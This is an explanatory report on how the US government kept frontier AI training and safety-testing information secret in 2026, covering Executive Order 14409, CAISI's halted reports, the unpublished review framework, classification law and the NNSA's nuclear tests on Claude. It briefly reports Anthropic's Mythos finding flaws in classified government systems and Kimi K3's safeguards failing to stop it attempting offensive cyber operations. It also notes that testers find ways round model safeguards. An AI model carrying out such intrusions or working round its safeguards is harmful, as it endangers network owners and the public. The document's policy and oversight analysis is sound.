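# Secrecy and Classification of Frontier AI Training and Safety-Testing Information

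## What is being kept secret, and what kinds of official secrecy exist?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and they have long kept some of what they know secret for commercial reasons. In 2026 the US government added national security as another reason. On June 2 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which directs several agencies to build "a classified benchmarking process" to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models, such as their ability to break into computer systems. A model that exceeds a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted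 partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it should not be read as a licensing requirement.

The government has therefore made its process for measuring AI models secret, but private companies own the models. How far official secrecy covers information that passes between the government and the companies depends on what the information is and which kind of secrecy applies.

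### Training information and safety-testing information

Training information is knowledge of how a company made a model. A model is stored as a huge file of numbers called weights. During training, the company feeds in text, computer code and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. The company chooses the algorithm, the data recipe (which material to use, in what proportions and order), the settings (such as the size of each adjustment) and the amount of computing power.

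Suppose a company finds, after many expensive trial runs, that its model reasons better when computer code makes up a certain share of the data and is introduced late in training. That share and schedule are training information. An engineer can remember them and repeat them in conversation, and a rival can discover them independently. The model's weights are too numerous to memorize, but a thief who copies the file can run the model without understanding how the company produced it.

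Safety-testing information comes from assessments of what a model could do that is dangerous. It includes:

- the test items, which lose much of their value once a developer can train a model on the answers;
- the methods testers use to draw out a model's full ability, such as giving it tools, more time or many attempts;
- the thresholds at which a result counts as alarming;
- the results themselves;
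- the details of safeguards, meaning the filters and training that make a model refuse harmful requests, and the ways testers found around them.

One such result became public in June 2026, when Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency, told a hearing that an AI tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The tool was Mythos, an Anthropic model to which the company had tightly limited access because of its hacking ability. An unnamed official then told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*. The agency and Anthropic both declined to comment, and readers had no report against which to check the two accounts. The result concerned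 both the ability of a commercial product and the weak points of government networks, and the case for secrecy is stronger for the weak points.

Companies can share both kinds of information with the government. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that companies joining the new review may face more probing questions about their models' architecture (internal design), training data and the results of red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave).

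### The bodies involved

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, and the industry's main point of contact in the US government. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 notice from its parent institute, NIST, reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because testers can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have carried out a dangerous request. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings.

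The National Security Agency (NSA) is the military intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects classified US networks. Its director sets the threshold for a covered frontier model. In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency was taking a key role in the voluntary testing program and that its deputy director did not say which companies were participating.

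The Office of the National Cyber Director advises the president on cybersecurity policy, and its head is one of the officials the NSA director must consult about the threshold. The most relevant body outside the United States is the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation that tests frontier models and publishes some of its findings.

### The forms of official secrecy

Classification is the most familiar form of official secrecy. President Barack Obama set out the US rules in *Executive Order 13526* (2009). They were still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a post by the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives unit that supervises the classification system.

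Only an official with original classification authority, the power to classify information in the first place, can start the process, and only for information that the government owns, produces or controls. The official then picks a level according to the harm that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause. The standard is "damage" to the national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. An official in significant doubt between two levels must choose the lower one. The order defines damage as harm to the national defense or foreign relations but does not define "serious" or "exceptionally grave", so choosing between levels is a matter of judgment.

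A classified document states its classification level, who classified it, the reason, and a date or event for declassification. It should also show which portions are classified and which are not. Anyone who later summarises or quotes the classified portions has to carry the markings forward. This is called derivative classification, and people can do it without having classifying authority themselves. For example, if an official classifies a test threshold, every later report that repeats the threshold is classified to that extent.

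Under the 2009 order, agencies can discipline employees, contractors and grantees who disclose classified information. Criminal penalties come from separate laws, chiefly the Espionage Act of 1917. The Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2017) describes a patchwork of laws under which the outcome depends on what a person disclosed, to whom and with what intent. Elsea (2023), an attorney at the same service, confirmed that no single statute covers every unauthorised disclosure. Some provisions apply only to people with authorised access, but many apply to everyone, including journalists. As of 2017, the government had never prosecuted a traditional news organisation for publishing classified information leaked to it. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 is broader, and commentators often contrast it with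 the American laws.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is a category below classification. An agency uses this label when a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires protection for information that is not classified. The CUI regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, applies directly to executive agencies and binds outsiders only through agreements they sign. In September 2026, ISOO (2026) required agencies to give contractors who need CUI a process for identifying it in information the contractors develop themselves. If a company tests models under such a contract, its own results could therefore be labeled CUI.

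Three further forms of secrecy rest on statutes. Restricted Data is the legal category for nuclear-weapon and related information, and it applies regardless of who produced the information. Export controls restrict the transfer of technology abroad or to foreign nationals, and they directly affect AI. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems* reported that in June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of its latest Mythos and Fable models to all destinations and all foreign nationals. A secrecy order forbids an inventor from disclosing the contents of a patent application.

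Commercial confidentiality covers most training information day to day and requires no official. A company decides what to withhold, binds its staff and partners by contract, and can sue people who take its trade secrets. The government can also owe a company confidentiality. For example, the 2026 order provides for nondisclosure and intellectual-property terms to protect the models that developers share.

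| Form of secrecy | Who decides | Whom it binds | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified information: Confidential (damage), Secret (serious damage), Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage) | An official with original classification authority | Officials, contractors and others with authorised access; some criminal laws bind everyone | Reprimand, suspension, dismissal or loss of access; in some cases prison, up to 10 years under the Espionage Act's general provision and longer for spying |
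| Restricted Data | Congress, through the definition in the Atomic Energy Act | Anyone who has the information, lawfully or not | Up to life in prison for disclosure with intent to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage |
| Controlled unclassified information | An agency, where a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires protection | Federal agencies; outsiders who have signed an agreement | Whatever the underlying law provides; discipline for agency staff |
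| Export-controlled technology | The Commerce Department, or the State Department for military items | Anyone who sends the technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for wilful violations, besides civil fines |
| Secrecy order on a patent application | A defense agency, whose finding the Commissioner of Patents must follow | The inventor and others who know of the order | Up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine; possible loss of the patent |
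| Commercial confidentiality | The company | Employees and partners under contract; anyone who steals a trade secret | Dismissal, damages or an injunction; up to 10 years in prison for trade-secret theft |

The life sentence for disclosing Restricted Data comes from the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, which covers people who hold the information unlawfully as well as those entrusted with it.

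### Clearance and need-to-know

A security clearance is only one of three conditions a person must meet to see classified information under the 2009 White House order. A clearance means that an agency has found the person eligible for access. The person must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know the particular information, so a clearance alone does not give access to every file at a given level. Officials in the executive branch judge this need by asking whether the person requires the information to perform or assist in "a lawful and authorized governmental function".

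For AI testing, the third condition is probably the hardest to meet. An academic who studies AI safety and holds a Top Secret clearance from an earlier job has no claim to see the NSA's test results, however relevant they are to the research. An engineer at the company that built the model has little more claim to see them. The 2026 White House order has officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the officials. A cleared employee also cannot pass a classified finding on to colleagues unless each of them meets all three conditions.

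Agencies may waive need-to-know for historians and some former senior officials. In an emergency, an agency head may also disclose classified information to people who would not otherwise qualify, if this is necessary to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The agency head must keep both the information disclosed and the number of recipients to a minimum. Special access programs limit access to a small group even among people with the right clearance. The 2009 order reserves these programs for exceptionally vulnerable or threatened information, unless a statute requires one. The Department of Energy grants separate clearances for Restricted Data.

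### Classified and unpublished

Much of what the public cannot see is not classified. In August 2026, Semafor's *View* reported that the White House had discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for evaluating the cyber risks of frontier models, and did not plan to release the details. Such a decision not to publish takes no particular legal form, and no official has to identify a harm, sign for the decision, mark a document or set a date when the secrecy ends.

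The 2026 order shows how close the two conditions can be. It describes the benchmarking process as classified but does not describe the voluntary framework that way, although officials could still classify parts of the framework. An official who described an unclassified part to a reporter might be disciplined but would not have broken the classification rules. Company staff who attended the discussions have to keep the unclassified parts confidential only to the extent that they agreed to or another law requires. A member of the public can request the document under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency can withhold it only on grounds found in that law, which include proper classification but not reluctance to publish.

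Cooperation alone can also keep information secret for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes months of private conversations between the administration and AI companies about their models' progress on the mathematics behind encryption. It reports that the administration asked the companies to pause the work, and that the news stayed secret from the summer until December. It mentions no formal order.

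Under the 2009 order, a leak does not automatically declassify information, so an official may have to decline to discuss a test result that is already in the newspapers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Espionage Act can protect national defense information even if no agency has marked it as classified, so disclosing unmarked information can still carry legal risk.

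## What has the US government withheld about frontier AI testing in 2026?

In 2026 the US government classified one part of its frontier AI testing, the benchmark for cyber capabilities, and declined to publish much of the rest. CAISI largely stopped issuing reports, and the White House withheld the rules under which companies submit models for review. In October the administration claimed those rules were also classified.

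### CAISI's agreements and the missing announcement

On May 5, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI before and after release. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which NIST said had been renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's policies. The Congressional Research Service noted that the original agreements with those two companies did not provide for public transparency about testing. Public knowledge of the results depended mostly on what CAISI or the companies chose to publish.

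The agreements allow testing in classified environments, but testing there does not by itself make a finding classified. The May notice did not indicate whether any of CAISI's evaluations had produced classified findings.

The notice disappeared within a week. The page showed an error message on May 11, and the link later redirected to CAISI's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). A Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, later attributed the removal to White House officials, who wanted the notice down while they completed an executive order. Removing it did little to keep the agreements secret, because it was an unclassified press release that news organisations had already covered.

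### What Executive Order 14409 classifies

President Trump signed the order on June 2, after calling off an earlier signing. A previous draft would have given the government 90 days with each model instead of 30, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The word "classified" occurs once in the White House order, in section 3(a), where it describes the benchmarking process that the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop. The same sentence requires them to determine the threshold for a covered frontier model, but it is unclear whether this is part of the classified process or a separate task whose secrecy the order leaves unspecified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) described both the process and the threshold as classified.

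Section 3(b) instructs the same agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers. Through it a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- help choose the "trusted partners" that will receive the model early, partly to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

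News reports often describe the window as 30 days before public release, which may come after the release to those partners. The section's nondisclosure terms protect the models but not the framework, which the agencies are free to publish or withhold.

The two sections are hard to separate completely. A developer that asks whether its model is covered learns something from the answer about where the classified threshold lies. A document explaining how to ask could therefore contain a few classified details even if the rest is harmless.

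The disclaimer of licensing in section 3(c) does not limit the government's powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so an outsider who suspects that the voluntary framework has become compulsory in practice cannot sue under the order to find out.

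### The halt to CAISI's reports

A week after the signing, the Journal reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. CAISI continued to test models and share its work inside the government.

The report offered two explanations for the halt. One was growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or, in Gizmodo's summary, develop biological weapons. The other was a contest for control over evaluations. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say in them, and complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman called the implementation of the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort" and did not explain the halt.

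The officials had told CAISI not to publish its assessments, which is different from classifying them. The June order could not justify classifying all of them either, because its secret benchmark concerns only cyber capabilities, not CAISI's work on biological weapons or on censorship in Chinese models.

The halt had at least one exception. In July CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. This was published even though the June order treats the subject as secret, so officials evidently did not consider every cyber finding too dangerous to release. They had less to protect in this case because outsiders could download Kimi K3's weights and test the model themselves.

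The UK institute's findings also reached the public through the developers. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documentation for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. Secrecy may explain only part of that gap, because the UK institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

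Members of both parties objected to the halt. In a June 26 letter, Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He accepted that the NSA's expertise was needed and that adversaries might steal or sabotage American technology. But he argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. The NSA could test models in secret without depriving businesses of such warnings.

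In an August 13 letter, Representative Ro Khanna cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The administration's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish such evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna asked the commerce secretary to justify the blocked reports, the removed documents and the departure of two CAISI leaders since April. The security case for withholding these findings is weak, because knowing that a chatbot repeats Chinese Communist Party talking points doesn't help a hacker.

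### The framework goes to industry

The White House met its August 1 deadline for the framework, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On August 3 an official confirmed to Axios that the framework was complete but would not describe its contents. The official said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The next day officials presented the framework to invited companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies attended. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published September 9, reported that the officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so even the companies that saw it had to work largely from memory. Semafor reported that the officials also told the companies they planned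 a public event later in August to promote the framework.

Companies without an invitation knew less, as did allied governments. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and the United Kingdom did not respond.

People briefed on the meetings described some of the contents. Most of what follows comes from an August 4 report, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and rests on unnamed sources:

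- **Coverage.** A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national-security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and disclaims any restriction on them after release.
- **Timing.** Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were close to public release instead of early versions.
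- **Custody.** During the 30 days the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access.
- **Reviewers.** Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and no single office is in charge.
- **Incidents.** Companies have no process for publicly reporting real-world harm caused by a model before its release, a gap that Axios reported in September.

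The limits on employees' access could be significant. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, read them as applying to a developer's own staff, who might be unable to use their newest model freely while the government examined it. Outsiders without the text cannot tell whether that reading is right, or how the loose definition of a covered model fits with the precise, classified threshold that the order calls for. One source told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling companies they would know such a model when they made one.

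The exclusion of open models may not last. Officials told companies at the August 4 meeting that they were considering adding open models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), an article in the conservative Daily Signal.

None of the reported terms reveals a test question, a numerical threshold or a weakness in a particular system. The leaked parts read like administrative rules, though the full document may contain more sensitive details.

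### The case for keeping it private

The administration said little in public to defend its decision, and the White House did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons. Mitchell reported two defenses of the secrecy, that there were national-security concerns and that the framework was still evolving. The second is a reason to expect revisions but not a ground for classification, which under the 2009 executive order depends on the damage that disclosure could cause.

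A Semafor opinion columnist argued in August that the government had little to hide, because the science of testing AI was immature and private companies knew far more about it. The columnist compared this to early aviation, which took decades of accidents, research and regulation to become safe. On this view, the reviews cannot certify a model as safe, and their main value is to give the government a head start in learning how new models could be used to attack other countries' systems or defend its own. A government would want to keep that knowledge private anyway.

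The head start is a good reason to protect the results of the reviews. If the NSA learns in July that a model can break into widely used software, defenders benefit from having a few weeks to fix the flaw before attackers hear of it. This is a much weaker reason to withhold the definition of a covered model or the list of participating agencies. The immaturity of the science makes a published verdict on a model's safety less meaningful, but it is also a reason to disclose the testing methods, because outside researchers cannot help improve methods they are not allowed to see.

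### What the critics would publish

Critics from left and right mostly conceded that some secrecy was justified but argued about its limits. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the program works.

In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that a government evaluation should give the public a reliable second opinion on whether a model is safe, in addition to the developer's own view. That opinion is of little use if nobody outside knows the criteria or the evaluators. People may suspect that a company won approval through political connections, or that the government blocked a model to punish its maker. Londoño agreed that officials should withhold details that could help someone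 mount a cyberattack, but wanted the restrictions limited to those details, with the definition of a covered model and the evaluation criteria made public.

On September 9 a coalition of 28 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote to the president. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called for the release of the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that officials might need to withhold some portions. The coalition cited public trust and two practical concerns: Congress was considering AI legislation without knowing the rules the executive branch was already applying, and sharing the framework only with the largest companies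 could put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

Smaller developers had told Nolan much the same. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval, and companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. Semafor reported a related worry in the industry that companies might stay out of the review because they had not been briefed and knew too little about it. If they did, secrecy would reduce the number of models the government examined.

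Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Publishing the text would let outsiders test that claim by checking whether a company faces any consequences for declining a review or doing badly in one.

The European Union's AI Office can also demand access to general-purpose models, but its powers are set out in the published text of the EU AI Act. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes this as the main difference. Governments have legitimate reasons to examine models, but under the US order they do so using a classified threshold and criteria that no outsider can see.

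### From unpublished to classified

Companies continued to submit models in the autumn. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or disclose that one had taken place. The public knew that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it, calling the process "productive".

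On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director told the nonprofit Protect Democracy, which had sued for the framework under FOIA, that all 30 records the office had found were exempt from release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal. Bot Mutiny, a little-known website, published the most detailed account, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which summarised the government's letter and its index of the withheld records.

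The index lists "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", a seven-page document dated July 31. The government's grounds for withholding it include Exemption 1, which covers properly classified records. The government was therefore claiming that at least part of the framework was classified, three months after an official had defended keeping unclassified things private.

That claim is hard to reconcile with officials having shown the document to private companies in August. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed with the lawsuit, argued that the framework appeared to be unclassified because the June order described only the benchmarking as classified and because officials had shown the document to those companies. If the claim is true, either everyone who saw the classified parts in August was eligible to see them, or officials left those parts out of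 the presentation, or someone classified the document afterwards.

The letter's warning that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" is also oddly worded, because it matches none of the three classification levels in the 2009 order. The closest is "exceptionally grave damage", the standard for Top Secret.

Most of the other records are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners that the government had cleared to receive a covered model early. The government claimed Exemption 1 for these too, along with protection for confidential business information, because it had drawn the names from the companies' customer lists. The messages run from June 25 to September 17, so officials were already clearing partners more than five weeks before they finished the framework meant to govern the process.

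CAISI, which became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn, lost more of its independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story of November 8, reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

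Cairncross, who had implemented the June order and helped halt CAISI's reports, lost his post on November 19. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, another republished Journal article, linked his departure to criticism of the administration's response to AI-enabled cyber threats and to a wave of outages caused by hurried software fixes. A person familiar with the change said Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. The article did not mention the dispute over secrecy. His successor, Kirsten Davies, previously the Pentagon's chief information officer, is serving in an acting capacity because the permanent post requires Senate confirmation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Kirsten A. Davies Named Acting Head of Office of National Cyber Director*. The framework was still unpublished in early December, two weeks after her appointment.

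## Can the government classify what a company learns about its own AI model?

The benchmark and the framework are government documents, so officials can classify them if a leak would do enough harm. A company's knowledge of its own model begins as private property, and officials generally cannot classify what the company learns using only its own money and staff. They can classify what it produces for the government and what government testers learn about its model. A company may do private research, government work and joint testing at the same time, which can make it hard to tell where a particular fact came from.

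### The conditions for classifying anything

The 2009 White House order, which is still in force, sets four conditions:

- an official with original classification authority makes the decision;
- the government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it;
- the information belongs to at least one of eight subject categories;
- the official concludes that a leak could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

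An official who significantly doubts that something needs to be classified must leave it unclassified. But nobody can enforce that rule in court, because under the order, the rule creates no rights subject to judicial review.

The second condition decides most AI cases, and its least certain word is "controls", which the 2009 order does not define. The order it replaced, issued by President Clinton in 1995, defined control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to information. That definition would exclude anything a company originated. The 2009 order's definition of "records" suggests a slightly wider reading, in which a contract can give an agency control of a contractor's files. On either reading, an official who merely has a copy of a company's document does not control its contents.

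### Subjects and motives

The subject categories cover most of what matters about frontier AI. One covers "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", which could include almost any training method if officials regard AI as strategically important. Another covers the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems and infrastructure, which would include most cyber findings. Tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon fall under the category for weapons of mass destruction. Cryptology is also listed, so government work on the mathematics of encryption would qualify.

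Foreign government information is a less obvious category. It includes material that another government supplies in confidence and material that the United States produces with another government under a confidentiality agreement. Under the order, leaking such information is presumed to cause damage. If CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested a model under such an agreement, officials would need little further argument to classify the results.

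The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. An official could not lawfully classify a poor test result to spare an agency embarrassment over a model it had already bought, or to help one developer against its rivals. But these bans depend on the official's motive. If the same result also shows how to break into the agency's network, the official has a legitimate reason to classify it, even though doing so also spares the agency embarrassment.

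The order also bans classifying basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security", but it defines neither "basic" nor "clearly related". A study of why larger models learn faster is probably basic research, while a method for making a model better at finding software flaws is applied and has an obvious link to security. General improvements in training are harder to place, because they improve a model's hacking along with its other abilities. If that is enough to make them "clearly related", the ban protects very little AI research. The ban mostly helps government-funded researchers, since privately funded work normally fails the ownership condition and so can't be classified anyway.

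Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified facts, including one in a test report, if the combination reveals something new that itself meets the standards for classification. For example, a list of known software flaws might be harmless until someone adds which of them a particular model can exploit in sequence.

The other rule applies once someone has requested a document under FOIA. Officials can then newly classify it only through a decision on that specific document, and the agency's head, deputy head or senior official for classification must direct or personally take part in that decision. If officials classified the AI framework after Protect Democracy asked for it, they had to follow this procedure.

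### What a company discovers by itself

If a developer's own staff find that their new model can break into a widely used operating system, officials cannot classify the finding under the order, because the government did not produce it and does not own or control it. This is true even though the finding fits at least one subject category and could do great damage in the wrong hands.

The Department of Defense's information security manual, as revised in January 2025, explicitly limits the classification of independent research and development, which an older department instruction defines as work that no grant sponsors and no contract requires. The manual applies to the NSA, which is part of the department. If the researchers had no access to related classified information, the department may not classify their results unless the government first acquires a proprietary interest or the researchers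 ask for classification. Researchers may refuse to apply for a clearance. If they do, and the government has acquired no interest in the work, the results stay unclassified, and the manual suggests considering other controls, such as export restrictions.

Showing the research to an agency probably does not change this. Under NASA's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 1203.405 Proprietary information* (2011), the agency advises the contractor when it declines to support a private proposal that it would want to classify "if it were under Government jurisdiction". NASA would already have the proposal, so the rule implies that possession alone does not bring information under government jurisdiction. This is only one agency's rule, but it would help a developer that had shown CAISI its research and later wanted to publish it.

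The answer is less clear for developers that already do classified work. OpenAI announced a deal in February 2026 to deploy its technology on the Defense Department's classified network, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump directs U.S. agencies to toss Anthropic's AI*. The main rule for contractors, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.13 Classification*, also covers information that they originate outside a classified contract. The government can classify such information only if it incorporates classified information that the contractor had already seen, and only if the government also owns, produced, commissioned or controls it.

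That test favors the company, because exposure to a secret is not enough by itself. The Defense Department's manual is less favorable, because it protects independent research only if the work was done without access to related secrets. It leaves unclear whether one cleared employee's knowledge counts as access by the whole company.

A contractor that believes its own discovery may need classification must protect it as if it were classified and submit it to the interested agency. The 2009 order gives the agency 30 days to decide. In the meantime, the contractor can normally mark the material as proprietary. The duty depends on the contractor's own belief, so a company that sees no need for classification doesn't have to submit anything.

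Restricted Data is exempt from the ownership condition. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that a scheme like Restricted Data for AI research would need new legislation and would face a strong constitutional presumption against it.

### Work done for the government

When a company produces information under a government contract, the ownership condition is usually easy to meet. In a classified contract, the agency must supply a specification identifying the classified elements of the work, and the company's cleared staff mark new documents accordingly. The company must return the government's material when the contract ends, although it can ordinarily keep copies for two years.

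Disputes are more likely over what the contract produced. A developer might adapt its commercial model for an intelligence agency by training a copy on classified reports. The original weights existed before the contract and would remain the company's. The agency would almost certainly treat the adapted weights as classified, because they may reproduce parts of the reports.

Know-how gained during the project is harder to assign. An engineer might learn that a different training schedule works better, then want to use it in the company's next commercial model. If the contract paid for the experiments, the government can argue that the company produced the knowledge for the government. If the company had already been testing the schedule, it can argue that the discovery came from independent research. Ownership would probably depend on the contract's terms and on records of who ran which experiment,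 and when.

### A government test of a company's model

When government testers write their own questions, set a threshold and report the results, the government has produced all of that information. Officials can classify it if it also meets the conditions on subject and harm. The NSA's cyber benchmark is a clear example.

Classifying a government report about a model's ability does not require the company to keep that ability secret. Suppose the NSA finds that a model can defeat a common type of firewall and classifies its report, and the company's testers later find the same thing without knowing of the NSA's work. The testers' finding still belongs to the company, although publishing it may reveal what the classified report contains.

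If the company hears the result from the NSA first, the case is arguable. A cleared manager might tell engineers only to "look at firewalls", and the engineers might then reproduce the finding in an ordinary test. The company could call this its own research, but the agency could answer that the instruction passed on classified information and that the test relied on that information.

Joint tests raise a similar problem. Government experts may work on the company's computers, leaving the company with a log of every prompt and reply. The experts wrote the prompts and the company's model generated the replies, but the order has no rule for separating the two. A written agreement made before testing starts, such as the intellectual-property terms in the June White House order, could settle who owns the logs.

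### The nuclear tests on Claude

Some tests draw on facts that are already classified, such as how a nuclear weapon works, so documents that repeat those facts need derivative markings even if a company employee writes them. The Defense Department's manual requires people who mark such documents to consult a classification guide or the source document, and not to rely on memory or on general rules about a broad subject.

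A test's results may therefore need different treatment from its questions. If an expert has marked which of a model's answers about bomb design are correct, the transcript confirms secret facts. A score alone may reveal nothing about bombs, but it does reveal something about the model. An official who wanted to classify the score would have to describe the damage that knowledge could do.

The best-documented case involves the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons. In April 2024 it began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet could give users dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The company announced the tests that November but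 disclosed no findings, "given the nature of this work", Firstpost's *Anthropic working with US Department of Energy's nuclear specialists* (2024) reported. It still planned to share results with scientific laboratories and others.

After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators for distinguishing worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic said the list was written at a classification level that let the agency share it with the company's team. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. The company has not disclosed whether any employees saw the detailed findings behind the list.

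The two sides also needed a way to check the classifier without exchanging secrets or users' conversations. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the process.

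Anthropic could publish a good deal about this work. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts in the artificial set and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that by August 2025 the company was using it on a limited amount of Claude's traffic. Anthropic acknowledged that in real use the classifier had wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. It also planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that competitors could build similar safeguards.

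The public still did not learn how much help Claude could have given someone trying to build a nuclear weapon. That finding easily meets the order's conditions, because government experts produced it, it concerns weapons of mass destruction, and a detailed account could help people find the useful answers. Some of the material may also be Restricted Data, which falls under the Atomic Energy Act rather than the order.

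The indicators came from the same tests, yet Anthropic could use them in a commercial product while the NNSA kept the underlying findings secret. That suggests the NNSA had left the indicators unclassified, though Anthropic did not say so directly. Outsiders have less reason to be satisfied with this arrangement, because the published accuracy figures come from prompts that Anthropic generated and the NNSA checked. An independent expert would need classified knowledge to judge whether the indicators had missed an important route to a weapon.

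### How private researchers become bound

A private researcher takes on most of the duties of the classification system by signing a nondisclosure agreement, usually Standard Form 312. The Defense Department keeps the signed form for 50 years, but the obligations continue indefinitely, even after the signer changes jobs, unless the government releases the signer in writing. Signers who are unsure whether something is classified must ask before disclosing it, and they assign to the government any payment they receive for an unauthorised disclosure.

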